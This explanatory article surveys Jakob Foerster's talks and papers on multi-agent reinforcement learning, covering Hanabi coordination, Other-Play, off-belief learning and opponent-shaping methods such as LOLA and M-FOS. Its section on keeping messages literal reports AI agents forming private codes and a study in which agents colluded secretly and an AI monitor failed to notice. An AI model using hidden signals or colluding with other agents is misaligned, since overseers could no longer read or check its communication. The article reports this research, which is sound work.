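# Jakob Foerster's interviews and talks on multi-agent learning and coordination

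## The interviews and talks, and the problem they describe

Jakob Foerster is a machine learning researcher at the University of Oxford who works on multi-agent learning, the study of AI systems that learn while other systems or people act and usually learn too. After a doctorate at Oxford, he worked as a research scientist at Facebook AI Research in California. He joined Oxford's engineering department in the fall of 2021, according to his University of Oxford staff profile, *Jakob Foerster*. In September 2024 he also returned part-time to Meta, Facebook's parent company (Cashin-Garbutt, 2025, *Deep RL and the future of AI*). In 2026 he became founding director of the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD), a government-backed lab that unites groups from Oxford, University College London (UCL) and Imperial College London, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford to host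 new UK AI Research Lab* (2026).

Much of Foerster's work uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent (a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions) learns by trial and error to collect more reward. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. Researchers designed the standard methods for a single agent. In podcasts, interviews and invited talks since 2020, Foerster has explained why those methods work less well when there are several agents.

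### What survives of the talks

The fullest record is TalkRL's *Jakob Foerster on Multi-Agent learning, Cooperation vs Competition, Emergent Communication*, a podcast interview that Robin Ranjit Singh Chauhan conducted in 2023. The transcript is complete, but the software that produced it got many words wrong. "Mforce" is M-FOS (Model-Free Opponent Shaping, a method from Foerster's group), and "query assignment" is credit assignment, the problem of working out which action earned a reward. The transcript also has Foerster saying that an earlier method, LOLA, assumes other agents are "non naive learners", which is plainly the reverse of what he meant. Foerster (2023) wrote in the abstract of a lecture from the same year, *Opponent-Shaping and Interference in General-Sum Games*, that such methods treat other agents as naive learners. The transcript is therefore good evidence for his arguments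 and examples, but not for technical terms unless an abstract confirms them.

Foerster gave versions of that lecture repeatedly. A recording from NeurIPS, a large annual machine learning conference, has nearly the same title, *Opponent-Shaping and Interface in General-Sum Games* (Foerster, 2022), where "Interface" is presumably a misprint. It is probably the invited talk that the conference lists as *Jakob Foerster* (Foerster, 2022). He gave an hour-long version at the 2023 Cooperative AI Summer School, according to Class Central's *Opponent-Shaping and Interference in General-Sum Games*. Foerster's *Opponent-Shaping and Interference in General-Sum Games* reuses the abstract word for word for an Oxford ethics seminar, which a university calendar entry (Foerster, 2024) dates to 7 February 2024. Because the talks are so similar, the four occasions are closer to one piece of evidence than to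 four.

*Multi-agent reinforcement learning and the future of AI* (Harris, 2020) is the source for Foerster's views in 2020. It is a summary by the podcast's host that shows which positions Foerster took, but not how he qualified them. *Learning for Collaboration, Not Competition with Jakob Foerster* (Strawn, 2022) has one substantive sentence, on why robust algorithms must allow for uncertainty in how agents interact. *Prof. Jakob Foerster* (Metacast, 2025) summarizes a 54-minute episode of Machine Learning Street Talk, lists its subjects with timestamps, and links to a transcript. Cashin-Garbutt interviewed Foerster after a seminar at the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London. The interview gives Foerster's own answers, edited for publication.

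Titles and recordings survive from Foerster's early seminars, including *agency in the era of learning systems* and *learning to cooperate, communicate and coordinate*. Another seminar, 87 minutes long, covered zero-shot coordination (cooperating well with a new partner at the first meeting), which Foerster used the card game Hanabi to study. Meetup's *Tech Lunch Talk with Prof. Jakob Foerster* is only a notice of another talk on cooperation.

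The abstract of a later talk, *Reinforcement Learning at the Hyperscale* (Foerster, 2024), is about running simulations and training together on graphics chips. *Keynote # 8 Jakob Foerster (Oxford University)* (Foerster, 2025) has a video but no abstract. Deep RL Course's *Jakob Foerster* has slides from an undated guest lecture. Foerster's most recent confirmed appearance is in the University of Oxford's *British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD) Festival launches with ambitious call*, from the second half of 2026.

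| Date | Occasion | What survives | What the text supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Towards Data Science podcast | Summary by Harris, the host | His positions, in another person's words |
| About 2020–21 | Seminars on agency, cooperation and zero-shot coordination | Recordings | Subjects and approximate dates |
| January 2022 | Robohub podcast | Show notes by Strawn | The theme only |
| December 2022 | NeurIPS Deep RL workshop | Recording | Title and date |
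| February 2023 | Oxford talk on opponent shaping | Abstract by Foerster | Exact technical claims, without the evidence |
| 2023 | TalkRL podcast | Full machine-made transcript from TalkRL | Arguments, examples and opinions at length |
| 2023 | Cooperative AI Summer School | Recording and course listing | Title and length |
| February 2024 | Oxford ethics seminar | Abstract by Foerster | The same claims as in February 2023 |
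| 2024 | Workshop at ICML, a machine learning conference | Abstract by Foerster, and video | The outline of the talk |
| January 2025 | Sainsbury Wellcome Centre | Edited interview by Cashin-Garbutt | Opinions, in edited wording |
| February 2025 | Machine Learning Street Talk | Show notes from Metacast | Subjects and their order |
| 2025 | World Models workshop at ICLR, another such conference | Video | That he spoke |
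| Undated | Guest lecture, deep RL course | Slides from the Deep RL Course | The lecture's outline |
| 2026, after June | BOLD launch festival | News report by the University of Oxford | One short statement |

Foerster may have given a second summer school lecture. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which runs the school, lists him on a schedule for 21 June 2024, but the same page has application notices for 2023. He is not among the speakers in the Foundation's *Cooperative AI Summer School 2025* (2025) or *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* (2026).

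### Non-stationarity and equilibrium selection

Foerster begins his explanation on TalkRL by saying that supervised learning is easy, a remark he calls flippant. In supervised learning, a developer has a set of examples with known answers and adjusts a model's weights until its errors are small. The examples and the measure of error stay the same while the model learns, so Foerster calls the problem stationary. Two training runs may end with quite different weights, but this doesn't matter because the developer can test on new examples whether the model has learned something general.

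Now put two learners in one environment. Write P(s′ | s, a, b) for the chance that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the first agent does a and the second does b. Write π₂(b | s) for the chance that the second agent's policy picks b in state s. What the first agent faces is an average over the second agent's choices:

P₁(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π₂(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

The rules of the world, P, are fixed, but the second agent is learning, so π₂ changes, and P₁ changes with it. An action that worked early in training can fail later even though the first agent has done nothing differently, and some of what it learned from the earlier experience is now wrong. This problem is called non-stationarity. Reinforcement learning with one agent is already messier than supervised learning, because the agent's own behaviour determines what data it sees, but the rules it faces are fixed.

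The usual shortcut is to treat P₁ as fixed. An agent that does this, improving its own reward while treating the other agents as part of the environment, is a naive learner. Foerster was arguing against this shortcut by 2020; Harris reports his view that agents benefit from recognising other agents as agents with their own thought processes. On TalkRL he adds that the first agent's actions enter the second agent's training data and so help determine what π₂ becomes. This allows opponent shaping, or choosing actions for their effect on how another agent learns.

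Suppose the learning does settle down. A natural resting place is a Nash equilibrium: a set of policies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. If J₁ and J₂ are the total rewards that the two players can expect, the policies π₁\* and π₂\* form a Nash equilibrium when

J₁(π₁\*, π₂\*) ≥ J₁(π₁, π₂\*) for every π₁, and J₂(π₁\*, π₂\*) ≥ J₂(π₁\*, π₂) for every π₂.

A game can have many equilibria, some far worse for everybody than others, and the definition of an equilibrium doesn't single one out. This is the problem of equilibrium selection. On TalkRL, Foerster says that the shifting problem and the surplus of equilibria make learning among other learners hard.

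### Four settings

How much this matters depends on who the other players are and what they want. Foerster distinguishes four settings by whether a developer can say in advance what a good policy would be.

The problem is easy to state when a team shares one reward and the developer controls every member. If θ stands for the weights of all the team's policies, the developer wants the θ that maximises the team's expected reward J(θ), which has the same form as a single-agent problem. There may be several best solutions, but it doesn't matter which one training finds, because the agents that trained together will also work together. Researchers use the term self-play for training agents together, or for testing them with the partners or opponents they trained with. Foerster is careful to say that the problem is easy to specify, not that it is easy to solve. For example, five players with ten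 moves each have 100,000 joint moves to choose from at every step.

Two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, are the other easy case. Here any Nash equilibrium will do. Foerster asserts this on TalkRL without proof, but the proof is short. Let J be the first player's expected reward, which the second player wants to keep low, and suppose that (a, b) and (a′, b′) are both equilibria. Then

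J(a, b) ≥ J(a′, b) ≥ J(a′, b′) ≥ J(a, b′) ≥ J(a, b).

Steps one and three hold because the first player cannot gain by switching strategies, and steps two and four hold because the second player cannot. The chain ends where it began, so all the quantities in it are equal. A player can therefore use its strategy from one equilibrium against an opponent using a strategy from another without doing any worse. The player does at least as well against an opponent whose strategy isn't part of any equilibrium.

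In a game that treats both sides alike, the common value is zero, which is why Foerster says such a player is guaranteed not to be beaten. The guarantee holds only on average, since a poker player with perfect strategy still loses hands. It also does not mean the player will win by as much as possible. For example, someone who plays rock, paper, scissors at random breaks even with everybody, including an opponent who always plays rock.

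The argument fails when the players' interests only partly conflict. Foerster's example is the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated two-player game in which each player gains by defecting in any single round, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Mutual cooperation might earn each player 3 points and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player nothing. Two players who always defect are in equilibrium and earn 1 point each per round. Two players who start by cooperating and then copy each other's last move earn 3 each, and they are also in equilibrium if the chance of another round is always at least two thirds. Aiming for just any Nash equilibrium is therefore not enough, and Foerster worries that naive learners are strongly biased towards the one in which both always defect.

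Cooperation with partners the developer does not control can fail even when everyone wants the same thing. Two walkers approaching each other in a corridor succeed if both keep left or both keep right, and otherwise collide. Self-play settles on one of these conventions and scores perfectly, but another training run may settle on the other. If it does, agents from the two runs collide whenever they are paired, although each is playing its part in an optimal equilibrium. In the zero-sum game, by contrast, agents from different equilibria could be swapped without harm.

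Harris reports an early version of the same worry. Agents that invent languages separately cannot understand each other, so in 2020 Foerster wanted them to learn language together. This helps little when the partner is a person, because nobody can set a person's policy.

Foerster does not claim to have proved that only two settings are easy; the zero-sum game is the only other one he can think of. There are more, such as games where every player has a single policy that is best whatever the others do, so no question of selection arises. But such games are rare, and they do not help with either of the hard settings as he describes them.

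### The gap that Foerster saw

The most famous successes of game-playing AI are on the easy side of this division. On TalkRL, Chauhan recalled a lecture in which Foerster classified the games researchers were then working on, with Go, chess, StarCraft and Dota all listed as zero-sum. Dota has teams of five, but a developer who runs all five players on a side is combining the two easy settings. Foerster himself brings up poker, which is hard to compute because players hide their cards, though everyone knows what would count as a solution. Chauhan remembered far less work on cooperative games in which the players see different things.

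Foerster cared about those games because he wanted computers to help people rather than beat them, and he analyses helping a person as a game of the same kind. The machine and the person share one reward, which is whatever the person wants, but the machine cannot fully observe it. The developer also has no control over the person's policy, so a team of agents can play perfectly in simulation and fail when a human replaces one of them.

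The division itself is mathematical and secure. The claim that the field had left a gap is a judgement about other people's research, and the support for it on TalkRL is a host's memory of a lecture, with no count of papers. Foerster's analysis also suggests a fairly innocent reason for the choice of games. Zero-sum contests have a clear target and score, so it was sensible to begin with them. It was less sensible to expect the resulting methods to carry over to cooperation, and the corridor example shows why.

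Researchers were still working on the selection problem in 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that at the summer school that August, Caspar Oesterheld of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed ways to improve outcomes without having to predict which equilibrium the agents will select. Marc Lanctot of Google DeepMind argued there that multi-agent AI has to move beyond models of perfectly rational adversaries.

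## Cooperating with unfamiliar partners: the lever example and the Hanabi experiments

Foerster was already talking about helping people rather than beating them in a September 2020 talk. In the abstract, which appears in Game AI Research Group's *Self-Play and Zero-Shot (Human-AI) Coordination (in Hanabi)* (2020), he named assistive technology and autonomous driving as applications. In both, a machine has to cooperate with people whose wishes it cannot fully observe and whose policies no developer can set. On TalkRL he uses an example about levers to explain how such cooperation can fail.

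### Ten levers

Two players each pull one of ten levers. Nine of the levers give a reward of 1.0 and one gives 0.9, but only if both players pull the same lever. Each lever is marked with its reward. The levers are not otherwise numbered or ordered, and the players cannot agree on a choice beforehand.

In self-play, a pair of agents settles on one of the nine better levers and earns 1.0 every time. Researchers then use a test called cross-play, which swaps partners between separately trained pairs. Each agent pulls the lever its own pair settled on, so the two match with a chance of 1 in 9 and the expected reward is about 0.11. Two strangers who thought about it would both pull the odd lever and earn 0.9. Self-play never finds this answer, because a developer who controls both players can always do better with a 1.0 lever.

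Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) point out in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, which Foerster co-wrote, that if all ten levers had a reward of 1.0, strangers could only guess and would average 0.1. Lowering the reward for one lever to 0.9 raises their average to 0.9, because both players can then single out that lever.

Whether the 0.9 lever is the best choice depends on the partner. With an agent trained by self-play, it earns nothing, while a guess among the other nine levers earns 0.11 on average. Hu and colleagues therefore pose zero-shot coordination as a question for designers. They ask what learning method several companies should all use if their agents will meet in situations nobody can foresee and the companies cannot coordinate on policies. Each agent's partner is then unfamiliar but also designed to be easy to work with. Only experiments can show whether people resemble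 such a partner.

Foerster also describes a repeated version, in which the players see which levers were pulled. Over 100 rounds, a team that trained together can follow any of 9^100 (roughly 10^95) sequences of 1.0 levers, all of them optimal. Explaining an arbitrary one to a human partner would be hopeless. People would more likely decide at random who repeats their lever and who copies it, and then both stay on that lever.

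### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues' own method, Other-Play, builds the stranger into the training. It needs a list of the game's symmetries, which are relabellings of actions, observations and states that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. Any shuffle of the nine 1.0 levers is a symmetry. Swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever is not, because that changes a reward. Write J(π₁, π₂) for the team's expected reward, Φ for the set of symmetries, and φ(π₂) for the second player's policy after relabelling φ. Self-play looks for the policies that maximise J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play maximises the average over all relabellings, each equally likely:

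E_{φ∼Φ} [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

A pair that has settled on a 1.0 lever now averages only 1/9, because the shuffle is equally likely to move the partner's choice to any of the nine 1.0 levers. A pair on the odd lever still scores 0.9. In larger games, the developer gives each agent its own random relabelling at the start of every training game, so a habit that depends on labels no longer helps.

The larger game in Foerster's work is Hanabi, in which players see everyone's cards but their own. The deck has five colours with ranks from 1 to 5, and the team scores a point for each card it plays in the right order, up to 25. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or spends one of eight shared hint tokens to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or one rank. Three wrong plays end the game. Hints are scarce, so good players infer more from them than their literal meaning.

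Foerster recalls on TalkRL that his first agents did very well in their own teams, but two runs of the same algorithm could produce completely incompatible teams. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which he co-wrote, reports scores only slightly above zero for mixed teams of learning agents. He could have steered the training with large amounts of human play, but he chose to use Hanabi to find out which algorithms can coordinate without it.

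In Hanabi, the symmetries are the ways of permuting the five colours. Hu and colleagues started from SAD (Simplified Action Decoder), at the time the leading learning method for Hanabi self-play, which averaged 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. Other-Play raised the cross-play score to 15.32. A Hanabi-specific aid, in which the agent also learns to predict whether a card is playable, raised it to 17.65 without Other-Play. The two together reached 22.07. Other-Play clearly works, but it contributed less of the gain than the Hanabi-specific aid.

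Hu and colleagues then had 20 members of a board game club each play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. Teams with the Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 points, and teams with the self-play agent averaged 9.15. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two. Both averages are higher than they would be under the usual rule in this research, because teams kept their points when they lost all three lives instead of scoring zero. Teams with the Other-Play agent lost all their lives in 45% of games, so under the usual rule their average could not have exceeded 13.75.

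### A problem with the problem

A year later, Foerster co-wrote an objection to this work, *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021). The paper formalizes the assumption that players share no labels. It finds that Other-Play is not always optimal, because several incompatible policies can tie for the best Other-Play score.

A small change to the lever game shows how Other-Play can fail. Suppose two levers give a reward of 0.9 and one of them also rings a bell. The bell distinguishes the levers, so no symmetry swaps them, and choosing either one earns the full 0.9 under Other-Play. One training run may pick the lever with the bell and another the silent lever, and agents from the two runs then fail to coordinate, just as self-play agents do. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that such ties, rather than poor optimisation, may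 explain the gap of about eight points that remained between self-play and cross-play when Other-Play was used without the Hanabi aid.

They proved that a shared rule for breaking ties repairs the method. But a rule such as "always take the bell" is an arbitrary convention, which the method was meant to avoid. They conclude that the 2020 definition misses its aim, since the best solution to the problem as stated is one that nobody wanted. They propose that designers may share only high-level ideas for an algorithm, not code, parameters or random seeds. This is closer to what people have in common when they meet, but it is informal, and nobody can prove a method optimal until someone decides what counts as a high-level idea.

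### Off-belief learning

Foerster had begun his doctorate with the opposite goal. His 2016 paper on learning to communicate showed that agents could invent their own protocols, which he hoped would lead towards language and intelligence. On TalkRL, he says that years later those protocols had become "a real issue" because they are so arbitrary. If "your third card is red" has come to mean "throw away your fifth card", a new partner has no way of knowing that. He also imagines a fleet of self-driving cars, trained together in simulation, that use their indicators to gossip about people.

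Off-belief learning prevents this. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, again with Foerster, start from a policy π₀ that picks moves at random. The new policy, π₁, values each action as if π₀ had made all the past moves and everyone will play π₁ from now on:

Q(a | h) = E_{s ∼ B(h)} [ R(s, a) + V(s′) ]

Here h is what the agent has seen and done, and B(h) gives the likely hidden situations s if all earlier moves were random. R is the immediate reward, and V is the value of the next situation s′ when everyone plays π₁.

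When a player who hints at random tells the agent that a card is red, the agent learns the colour, because the rules require hints to be true. It learns nothing about whether it should play the card, because the player had no reason for choosing that hint, and so no private code can form. The agent still gives useful hints because it expects its partner to act sensibly on the facts.

A toy game in the paper shows why agents must treat past and future moves differently. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog. She can switch on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal, or quit and take 1 point. Bob gains 10 for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Self-play agents use the light as a code, and in cross-play they score +10 about half the time and −10 the rest. An older approach treats the partner's future moves as random too, so Alice has no reason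 to help and quits. With off-belief learning, Alice shows Bob the animal and they reliably score 5.

Some conventions are useful, however. In Hanabi, a hint about a 1 usually means that the card is playable. Hu and colleagues bring such conventions back in stages. A level 2 player interprets past moves as if a level 1 player had made them, a level 3 player does the same with level 2, and so on. They prove that each level has a unique solution for a given starting policy and a fixed amount of randomness in how actions are chosen, so separate runs should arrive at the same conventions.

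The table gives their average scores for two players. Clone Bot is a stand-in for a human player, trained to imitate games from an online platform. The SAD agents had different network designs, so their row is only roughly comparable.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
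| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 reaches nearly 21 points without any conventions. It scores slightly lower than Other-Play in cross-play but much higher with Clone Bot, so good cross-play doesn't ensure good play with people. This is because Other-Play rules out codes based on particular colours but still allows others. Its training runs consistently produced agents that used rank hints to signal that a card should be played. Agents from different runs therefore played well together, but they averaged only 4.05 points with an agent that preferred colour hints.

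A unique solution need not be a good one either. "Off-Belief Learning" handles simultaneous moves by putting them in order and hiding the first from the second player. In the ten-lever game, the second player assumes that the first chose at random, so a 1.0 lever looks slightly better than the 0.9 lever. If its own choices have little randomness, it picks evenly among the nine 1.0 levers. The first player expects this and does the same. They earn about 0.11 on average, and further levels of off-belief learning don't help. The method therefore does not solve Foerster's introductory example, though it is good at removing private meanings from moves.

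### Tests with people

By 2023 Foerster was describing the play of the higher levels as "extremely human compatible". He had made a weaker claim for Other-Play, which he called only a partial answer in the abstract of his Fields Institute talk, *Zero-Shot (Human-AI) Coordination (in Hanabi) and Ridge Rider*. The evidence in the off-belief paper came from play with imitations of people, but researchers outside his group have tested the claim with actual people.

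In the first experiment, in 2021, a group led by Ho Chit Siu had people play with an Other-Play agent and with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports that people rated the learned agent poorly despite its high scores with other AI agents. The experiment left open whether people would ever prefer a learned partner to a rule-based one.

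The 2025 study answers that question with 241 participants. Each played four games with one agent and four with another, without knowing which agents they were, and rated both on teamwork, trust and predictability. Off-belief agents received some of the highest ratings, above the rule-based programs. Other-Play again did poorly, with ratings about the same as SmartBot's. These results are the best support for Foerster's claim, and they come from a group with no stake in the method.

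The same study gives reason to doubt that a higher-scoring agent is a better partner. The score that a person and an agent reached together correlated only weakly with the person's rating (r = 0.20, excluding an agent that moved at random), and the agents' average scores with unrelated AI agents did not correlate significantly with the ratings. Participants could also press a button when a move looked questionable. In 43% of the presses that followed an agent playing a card, the information available to the agent was already enough to establish that the card was unplayable. The correlations rest on only eight agents, so they are weak evidence about which training goal would be better, but the button presses do show that people mind visible blunders.

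Foerster's group built a cheaper test, described in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025). They trained "human proxies" on 101,096 two-player games from an online Hanabi site, then improved them by reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from human play. Playing with these proxies, level 4 of off-belief learning averaged 21.04 points and Other-Play averaged 13.91. The proxies averaged 22.76.

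The challenge's results are also relevant to Foerster's decision to do without human data. The best method that learned from a small public set of 1,858 games scored 19.41, below off-belief learning, which relies on general principles instead. The same method scored 22.59 when given the entire collection, above off-belief learning, but the proxies had learned from that same collection, which favours any method trained on it. All the games came from players who follow one family of conventions, and no person has yet played in the challenge. A score of 21 suggests that an agent would coordinate well with experienced online players, but it is weaker evidence of how the agent would do with a family trying the game for the first time.

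Foerster also co-authored *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), in which two agents trained on human games outscored experts when each played with a wide range of unfamiliar people. The experts, who all had more than 500 hours of play, still did better with one another.

### Language models as partners

In Foerster's recent papers, language models do not coordinate easily with strangers, even though they have absorbed a great deal of human convention. Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025), in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, used a word game in which one player gives hints that a teammate must understand and an eavesdropper must not. They took ten games that pairs of people had played against a model eavesdropper, and replayed them with a model in place of the human teammate. The human pairs had won 40% of the games. Claude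 3.7 won about 17%, and no other model won more than 7%.

The models were also poor at taking the eavesdropper's perspective. Several reasoning models predicted that the eavesdropper would guess the code on nearly every turn, but it did so on about 52% of turns. The older Llama 3.1-70B did better. These results come from a small sample of ten games, and all the models are now well out of date.

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on nine small games, including the cat and dog game. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast had high failure rates in seven of the nine, even when paired with copies of themselves. In one cat and dog game, Gemini 3 Pro noted that there was no real reason to prefer either meaning, but still reasoned that a light naturally means "cat", while GPT-5.2 found it natural that a light means "dog". Two much smaller models,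 Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, found the safe answer, which was to pay to show the animal.

More reasoning did not reliably help. It made some smaller models more likely to imagine a shared convention, but made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the safe option more often. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol chose the safe option far less often than GPT-5.2.

Words also change the coordination problem, because the earlier theory assumed that players have no shared labels. In Hayler and colleagues' version of the lever game, one lever pays slightly more and another is marked with a big red arrow. Players could coordinate by always choosing either lever, but most of the models switched between the two.

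Their proposed remedy follows the logic of zero-shot coordination. Developers agree on a short set of written principles, such as avoiding any signal that could just as well mean the opposite. With these in the prompt, Grok 4.1 Fast failed less often in six of the nine games and GPT-5.2 in five. The principles helped much less when models wrote a complete program for playing the game instead of choosing each move. They also made agents too cautious in games where the players should work out a convention as they go, as people would with the repeated levers. Hayler and colleagues note that off-belief learning has the same weakness, because it treats a partner's earlier moves as random.

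### Keeping messages literal

On TalkRL, Foerster suggests a safety use for off-belief learning. If many AI systems exchange messages, developers might want a guarantee that the messages carry only their literal meaning. For example, a message that GDP should grow by 5% should mean only that.

This is a suggestion, and he cites no experiment for it. Going from Hanabi to ordinary language is also a large step. Hanabi's rules make every hint true and fix what it means, so agents can still rely on the literal meaning once their private code is gone. Ordinary language has no such rules, so somebody would have to define the literal meaning of a sentence before a training method could enforce it.

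Recent work has made more progress on detecting hidden messages than on preventing them. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* (2026) reports that classifiers reading the models' internal activity detected secret cooperation almost perfectly in one test, while an AI monitor reading the conversation could not. The classifiers were less reliable in other scenarios.

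## Influencing how others learn: experiments in repeated games and a driving anecdote

In Hanabi and the lever game, the players share a goal. Foerster's other long-running subject is opponent shaping, which means influencing how another agent learns, in games where the players' interests partly conflict.

### Why naive learners defect

Foerster's usual example is the iterated prisoner's dilemma. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses a version in which each player scores −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 0 and the other player scores −3. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own score by 1 and raises the other player's by 2.

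When the game repeats, each player can decide whether to cooperate based on what the other did earlier. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs for a tournament of the repeated game. As Foerster recounts on TalkRL, people worked for many hours on complicated strategies, but the winner was a few lines long. That program, tit for tat, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Mutual tit for tat and constant mutual defection are two of the repeated game's infinitely many equilibria.

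The payoffs show why naive learners still end up defecting. Suppose that a player's partner cooperates with probability p after the player has cooperated, and with probability q after it has defected. Cooperating costs the player 1 point now and brings an extra 2(p − q) points in the next round. It therefore pays if

2γ(p − q) > 1

where γ is the value of a point in the next round relative to a point now. Foerster and colleagues set γ to 0.96, so the gap between p and q must be larger than about 0.52. Tit for tat has a gap of 1, but agents that start with random policies rarely have a gap this large, so each learns to defect.

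Each agent also has no reason to widen its own gap, because a naive learner treats its partner's policy as fixed. Under that assumption, rewarding the partner cannot change how it behaves. In 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98, which corresponds to almost constant mutual defection.

### LOLA: looking one learning step ahead

The paper's method, LOLA, gives an agent a reason to reciprocate. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the weights of the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ for the total reward that each can expect. A naive learner changes its weights in the direction that most increases its own reward while θ₂ stays fixed:

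θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁

Here ∇₁ is the gradient with respect to θ₁, and δ is the size of the step. A LOLA agent first predicts the step that a naive opponent will take next, with step size η:

Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂

It then estimates its own reward after that step. For a small step, this is approximately

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁

The opponent learns from games against the first agent, so the predicted step depends on θ₁. Differentiating through it adds a second term to the update:

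θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

(Foerster and colleagues leave out a further term for the effect of θ₁ on ∇₂V₁.) The factor ∇₂V₁ measures how much the first agent gains from a change in the second agent's policy. The factor ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how the first agent's policy changes what the second has reason to learn. In the prisoner's dilemma, the first agent gains when the second cooperates more, and the second has more reason to cooperate if the first rewards it for doing so. The extra term therefore pushes the first agent to widen its gap between p and q, and so move towards tit for tat.

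Foerster worked on LOLA during an internship at OpenAI. On TalkRL, he says he will always remember that the first run of the first implementation produced tit for tat. The published results suggest this wasn't a fluke. Over 50 runs, Foerster and colleagues found that LOLA agents played tit for tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for naive learners, and earned an average reward of −1.06. When the agents had to estimate the gradients from sampled games, they played tit for tat 66% of the time and averaged −1.17.

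LOLA also worked in the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent collect coins on a small grid. An agent gains 1 point for taking any coin but loses 2 points whenever the other agent takes a coin of its colour. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. This fell to about 60% when they had to infer the other agent's policy from its behaviour instead of reading its weights.

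On TalkRL, Foerster names three faults in LOLA. It assumes the other agent is a naive learner, looks only one learning step ahead, and needs higher-order derivatives, which are noisy when an agent has to estimate them from experience.

The first fault is most serious when two LOLA agents meet, because each expects the other to adapt. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022), which Foerster co-wrote, calls this behaviour "arrogant". In the game of chicken, for example, two drivers head towards each other. Each gains 1 point by going straight if the other swerves, but both lose 100 if neither swerves. A LOLA agent tends to go straight, which teaches most learners to swerve. When two LOLA agents play each other, both tend to go straight, and they average about −86 points.

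### M-FOS: a game whose moves are policies

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (M-FOS; Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022), another paper from Foerster's group, avoids these faults by treating the whole learning process as a larger game. Each move in this game is the choice of a policy for an entire episode of the prisoner's dilemma. The M-FOS agent sees the policies that both players used in the last episode and picks its next one. Its reward is its total score in the episode that follows. The other player learns from that episode and changes its policy, so the M-FOS agent faces a new situation at its next move.

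Write φ₁ᵗ and φ₂ᵗ for the two policies in episode t, and R₁ for the M-FOS agent's score. Training looks for the rule for choosing policies that maximises

E [ Σₜ R₁(φ₁ᵗ, φ₂ᵗ) ], where φ₂ᵗ⁺¹ = f(φ₁ᵗ, φ₂ᵗ)

Here f is the other player's learning rule. The M-FOS agent doesn't need access to f or have to differentiate through it, because it observes the results. The sum covers 100 episodes, so a move that loses points early can still raise the total. Ordinary reinforcement learning can solve this problem because M-FOS treats the other player's learning as part of the game's rules.

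The table gives average scores per round in the prisoner's dilemma, from the tournament that Lu and colleagues ran.

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| M-FOS and naive | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

Against a naive learner, M-FOS plays something like tit for tat until its opponent cooperates, then alternates between outright defection and a policy that rewards cooperation just enough to keep it going. The naive learner ends up with less than the −2 it could have got by always defecting, because it changes its policy too slowly to keep up.

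Lu and colleagues then removed that handicap by giving M-FOS an opponent that could see its next policy and work out the best reply. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, using a strategy close to extortion, which William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. An extorter defects if the other player defected, and usually, but not always, cooperates if the other player cooperated. The other player's best reply is still to cooperate, though most of the benefit goes to the extorter.

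The result against LOLA is less solid than it looks in the table. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two optimisation methods and reported the better result for each pairing. M-FOS learned to exploit LOLA only when trained with a genetic algorithm. With the other method, the two agents cooperated and scored about −1.03 and −1.02.

Two M-FOS agents can also learn to shape each other, which Foerster calls meta self-play. Simply training them together is unstable, and the outcome depends heavily on where they start. Lu and colleagues therefore began by pairing each M-FOS agent only with naive learners, then gradually replaced these with another M-FOS agent. The final policies were mostly tit for tat.

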